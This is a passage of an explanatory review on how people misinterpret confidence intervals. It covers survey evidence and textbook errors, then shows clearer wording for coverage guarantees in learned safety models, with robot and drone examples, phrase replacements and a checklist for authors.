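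Afterwards, the researchers asked the master's students which questions they would have preferred to skip. Of the 144 who replied, 18 would have skipped all eight and only 15 would have skipped none. Sixty percent would have skipped statement 3, but only 20% would have skipped the "95% confident" statement. Removing the unwanted answers raised the acceptance rate of every statement, true or false.

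García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana concluded that the master's students had some understanding, because their overall pattern of answers favoured the two added statements. But comparing the statements one by one showed no noticeable difference. The first added statement is also rightly disputed. The claim that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4 is true exactly when the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4, so giving the claim a probability of 0.95 is the same as accepting statement 4. A student who accepts both is consistent but may not understand coverage.

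### Results that do not depend on the disputed answers

The disagreement about "95% confident" affects only part of the evidence. Morey and colleagues examined the answers of 151 master's students and researchers from the original survey. The table shows how many answered correctly under three marking schemes. The middle row is an upper limit calculated from the published figures. Nineteen people accepted exactly one statement, and at least 13 of them accepted statement 6, so at most six accepted only "95% confident".

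| Marking scheme | Participants with every answer correct |
|---|---|
| All six statements are false | 3 (2%) |
| Either answer to "95% confident" counts as correct, and the other five statements are false | At most 9 (6%) |
| Statements 1 to 5 are true and statement 6 is false, as Miller and Ulrich's readings imply | 7 (5%) |

Allowing "95% confident" also does not change the results for statement 4, where half of the master's students and 59% of the researchers accepted "95% probability".

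Someone who allows statement 4 as well still has to explain two other results. First, 63% of these participants accepted statement 6, although the true mean does not change from one experiment to the next. Some may have read the statement too quickly and mistaken it for the correct definition.

Second, many answers contradicted each other. Anyone who accepts statement 4, that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability, should also accept statement 1, that it is above 0 with at least 95% probability. Only 51% of those who accepted statement 4 did so. Accepting statement 4 and rejecting statement 1 is inconsistent under any definition of probability. Some participants may have taken statement 1 to mean a probability close to 95%, but the contradiction makes it hard to believe that most had a clear alternative meaning in mind.

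In the surveys, many trained people accepted the incorrect statement that a computed 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, and few could reliably tell correct statements from incorrect ones. The surveys do not show how often the same people would make this mistake in their own work.

The review also does not show how often engineers make this mistake. Most participants in the surveys were psychologists, clinicians or students. No survey in the table by Lytsy and colleagues has engineers or verification researchers as its stated population, although the 1,479 scientists surveyed in China may have included some engineers. The review covers only people, so it offers no evidence on how language models interpret confidence statements.

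Mathematical training does not always prevent similar errors, though people who build confidence sets might do better than psychologists because they work with the formulas. In one survey, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions about whether a statistically significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. Specialists in learned dynamics have also mixed up coverage and posterior probability in published theorems.

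### Teaching and presentation

Textbooks may be partly responsible for these misreadings. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Improving the Interpretation of Confidence and Credible Intervals*, examined 23 introductory statistics books, mostly for students of psychology and the social sciences. They found at least one incorrect interpretation in 21 books and a correct definition in four. Fourteen books attached the confidence level to a particular interval, and ten described the values inside the interval as likely or plausible. Hoekstra and colleagues counted "we are 95% confident that this interval includes the parameter" as an error of the first kind, so a more lenient reader would find that error in fewer than 14 books.

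They suggest that teachers present confidence and credible intervals side by side and show many intervals from the same procedure, so that students can see that some miss the true value. They did not test these suggestions.

In *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, Kalinowski, Lai and Cumming (2018) tested a teaching method. They first surveyed 101 students online, most of them postgraduates. A quarter believed that raising the confidence level makes an interval narrower. Someone who believes this about a learned model would expect a smaller δ to improve β, but it makes β worse.

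The researchers then interviewed 24 of the students and showed them a computer program that draws a bell-shaped curve over each interval. The students could change the sample size and the confidence level and watch the interval grow or shrink. The average number of misconceptions per student fell from 4.6 to 2.0 by the end of the interview. Most of the improvement was in understanding the shape of the curve and the effects of sample size and confidence level. Misconceptions about the definition of a confidence interval hardly changed.

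The study had no control group, and the second measurement came minutes after the lesson, so it does not show whether the improvement lasted. It also did not measure the mistaken belief that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying in the interval, though its list of misconceptions included confusing the true mean with future sample means. The program might encourage that belief, because it shows how likely each point is to be the true mean and displays the confidence level as an area under the curve. These are features of a posterior distribution, which requires a prior.

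Other researchers have tested whether people draw better conclusions from confidence intervals than from significance tests, which show only whether the data would be surprising if there were no effect. In studies of Australian students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean there was no effect. When the researchers presented the same kind of result as a confidence interval, only 13% drew that conclusion.

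This is useful for safety reports. A reader could take "no failures in 20 trials" to mean that the robot never fails, while "the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.139" makes it clear that the robot might still fail. But the studies compared two ways of presenting results and do not show that readers of the second version understood what 95% meant.

Replacing "probability" with "confident" does not seem to help much either. In the Dutch survey, 59% of the researchers accepted the sentence with "95% probability" and 55% accepted the one with "95% confident". This was not an experiment, because everyone saw both sentences, but an author still cannot rely on the word "confident" to prevent the misreading.

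### The term "compatibility interval"

Some statisticians want to rename confidence intervals "compatibility intervals". An interval would then be read as the range of values compatible with the data, given the assumed model. Lytsy and colleagues call this a more modest interpretation than one that tries to locate the true value. They also mention "uncertainty interval", a name that critics say could still hide errors from bias or other sources. They cite no test of whether either name reduces misreading.

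The word "compatible" suits some intervals better than others. The robot's Clopper–Pearson interval, [0.011, 0.064], contains every slip rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of 6 or fewer slips in 200 moves and at least a 2.5% chance of 6 or more. It is reasonable to call these slip rates compatible with the data.

The Hoeffding interval runs from 0 to 0.126, but neither endpoint is compatible with the data. A robot with a slip rate of 0 could not have slipped six times, and a robot with a slip rate of 0.126 would slip at most six times in only about two of every million datasets. One-sided intervals have the same problem. The exact 95% upper bound of 0.058 corresponds to [0, 0.058], which also contains the impossible value 0.

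The new name has an advantage when the confidence set is empty. "No shared slip rate is compatible with these data" correctly suggests that the assumption of a shared rate may be wrong, whereas "95% confidence set" suggests that the set is probably right. An author who prefers the new name still has to state the procedure and its coverage, because the name includes neither.

### Rewriting a published lemma

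A typical confidence statement is the first lemma in the 2024 paper by Schnitzer and colleagues on policies for uncertain environments. It states that the true, unknown decision process "is contained in" the learned interval model with probability at least 1−γ, where γ is their symbol for δ. The sentence does not mention the data or how the intervals were calculated, so someone who has already built an interval model could easily apply the probability to that particular model.

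In the paragraphs before the lemma, Schnitzer and colleagues divide γ among the unknown probabilities and calculate a Wilson score interval for each one. This is a standard interval for proportions that uses a normal approximation, and they correct for counts being whole numbers.

The approximation is a problem for the lemma because it can be poor for rare transitions when the error rate is tiny. Suppose γ is 10⁻⁴, the value used in the experiments, and there are 1,000 unknown transitions, so each interval has an error rate of 10⁻⁷. If a rare transition occurs once in 200 trials, the approximate formula gives a lower limit of about 0.00004 for its probability. If the true probability is just below that, the transition will occur at least once in about 0.8% of datasets, and the interval will miss the true value in all of them. That is about 80,000 times the permitted error rate. These misses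 can make a safety bound too optimistic if the rare transition is helpful, such as a last-second recovery. For the same data, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and that interval's error rate is guaranteed to be at most 10⁻⁷.

A clearer version of the lemma would therefore use Clopper–Pearson intervals. It also needs β, because the original lemma concerns only whether the set contains the true model. Schnitzer and colleagues measure performance by, for example, the probability that a drone reaches its target safely. In that case β is one minus the lowest such probability in the set. The lemma could read:

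> Let P* be the fixed but unknown transition probabilities of one environment, n of which must be estimated. For each action in each state, we choose in advance how many independent transitions to record. From these data, D, we calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval with error rate δ/n for each unknown probability. Let C(D) be the set of all models whose probabilities lie within these intervals, and let β(D) be the highest failure probability of policy π across these models. Then, whatever P* is, at least a fraction 1−δ of repetitions of this procedure produce a set C(D) that contains P*. Whenever C(D) contains P*, π fails in the real environment with probability at most β(D).

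The probability now refers to repetitions of the procedure, and the condition in the last sentence links δ to β. The bound also holds if the engineer chose the policy using the same data, because it applies to every policy at once. Someone who records whole runs instead of a fixed number of transitions may need confidence sequences.

A credence for a particular set belongs in the report of the results, in a separate sentence that gives the prior. For the robot beside the stairwell, the coverage statement could be:

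> We recorded 200 moves, a number fixed in advance, and counted 6 slips. Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 gives an interval of [0, 0.126] for the slip rate. At any slip rate in this interval, the robot falls in at most a third of its three-move runs. If the moves are independent and the slip rate is constant, this procedure produces an interval that contains the true slip rate in at least 95% of repetitions.

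The credence would follow separately:

> If we assume all slip rates are equally likely before seeing the data, the posterior probability that this robot's slip rate lies in [0, 0.126] is above 99.99%. If we instead use a prior based on 1,000 moves by an earlier robot, which slipped in 15% of them, the probability is 35%.

Reporting both credences makes the 95% hard to mistake for either one. Readers can also see that they need to judge how similar the two robots are.

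### A guarantee with three probabilities

The main theorem of Schnitzer and colleagues needs even more careful wording because it covers environments the system has not yet encountered. In one experiment, a simulated drone must reach a target without hitting obstacles, and the weather varies from flight to flight. The researchers tested a policy on 300 randomly drawn sets of weather conditions and learned an interval model for each. The result contains three error rates.

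| Figure | What varies |
|---|---|
| 0.29, the failure probability (β) | Runs of the drone in the same weather conditions |
| 0.027, the share of weather conditions in which β may not hold | Weather conditions |
| 0.01, the error rate of the whole procedure (δ) | The 300 sampled sets of conditions and the runs recorded in them |

A full statement would be: "In at least 99% of repetitions, the procedure gives a performance level that the drone reaches in all but at most 2.7% of weather conditions. In this experiment, that level was a 71% probability of reaching the target safely." Shortening this to "safe with 99% confidence" would leave out the failure probability of up to 29% in the conditions the guarantee covers, and the 2.7% of conditions it may not cover. Even if the guarantee holds, the drone could fail in up to 31% of flights averaged over all weather conditions, because it might always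 fail in the 2.7% of conditions outside the guarantee. The 99% also relies on the Wilson intervals, so it needs the same qualification as the lemma.

### Replacing common phrases

Authors often need a short sentence for an abstract or a press release. The replacements below are longer than the usual phrases, but they keep the information readers need.

| Common wording | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
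| "The true model lies in the learned set with probability 95%." | It could refer to a set already computed. | "For at least 95% of datasets, our method produces a set that contains the true model." |
| "We are 95% confident that the slip rate is below 0.126." | Many readers will take this as a probability. | "The upper limit on the slip rate is 0.126, from a method whose limits are correct for at least 95% of datasets." |
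| "If we repeated the test, the slip rate would be below 0.126 in 95% of cases." | The limit varies between tests, but the slip rate does not. | "If we repeated the test, the new upper limit would be above the true slip rate in at least 95% of cases." |
| "The robot is safe with 95% confidence." | It leaves out β. | "The calculated limit on the robot's failure probability is 33%, from a method whose limits are correct for at least 95% of datasets." |

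### A checklist for authors and reviewers

An author can go through these questions before publishing a confidence statement, and a reviewer can ask them afterwards.

1. Does the probability refer to a procedure or to a set with its limits already filled in? A probability for a particular set needs a prior.
2. How many times did the system try each action, and what determined when data collection stopped?
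3. Which formula produced the intervals, and does it guarantee coverage at the error rate used for each one?
4. How did the authors divide δ among the unknown transitions, and among repeated looks at the data?
5. Does the statement give β as well as δ, and explain that β concerns runs while δ concerns datasets?
6. What does the guarantee assume about independence, changes in the system and transitions that never occurred in the data?
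7. Is the set empty, or so wide that it excludes almost nothing?
8. If there is a credence, what is the prior, how much does the result change under other reasonable priors, and does the credence refer to the set or to β?
9. How many other systems or versions did the developer test, and how many of them failed?
10. Do the abstract and the summary keep the conditions and both numbers?
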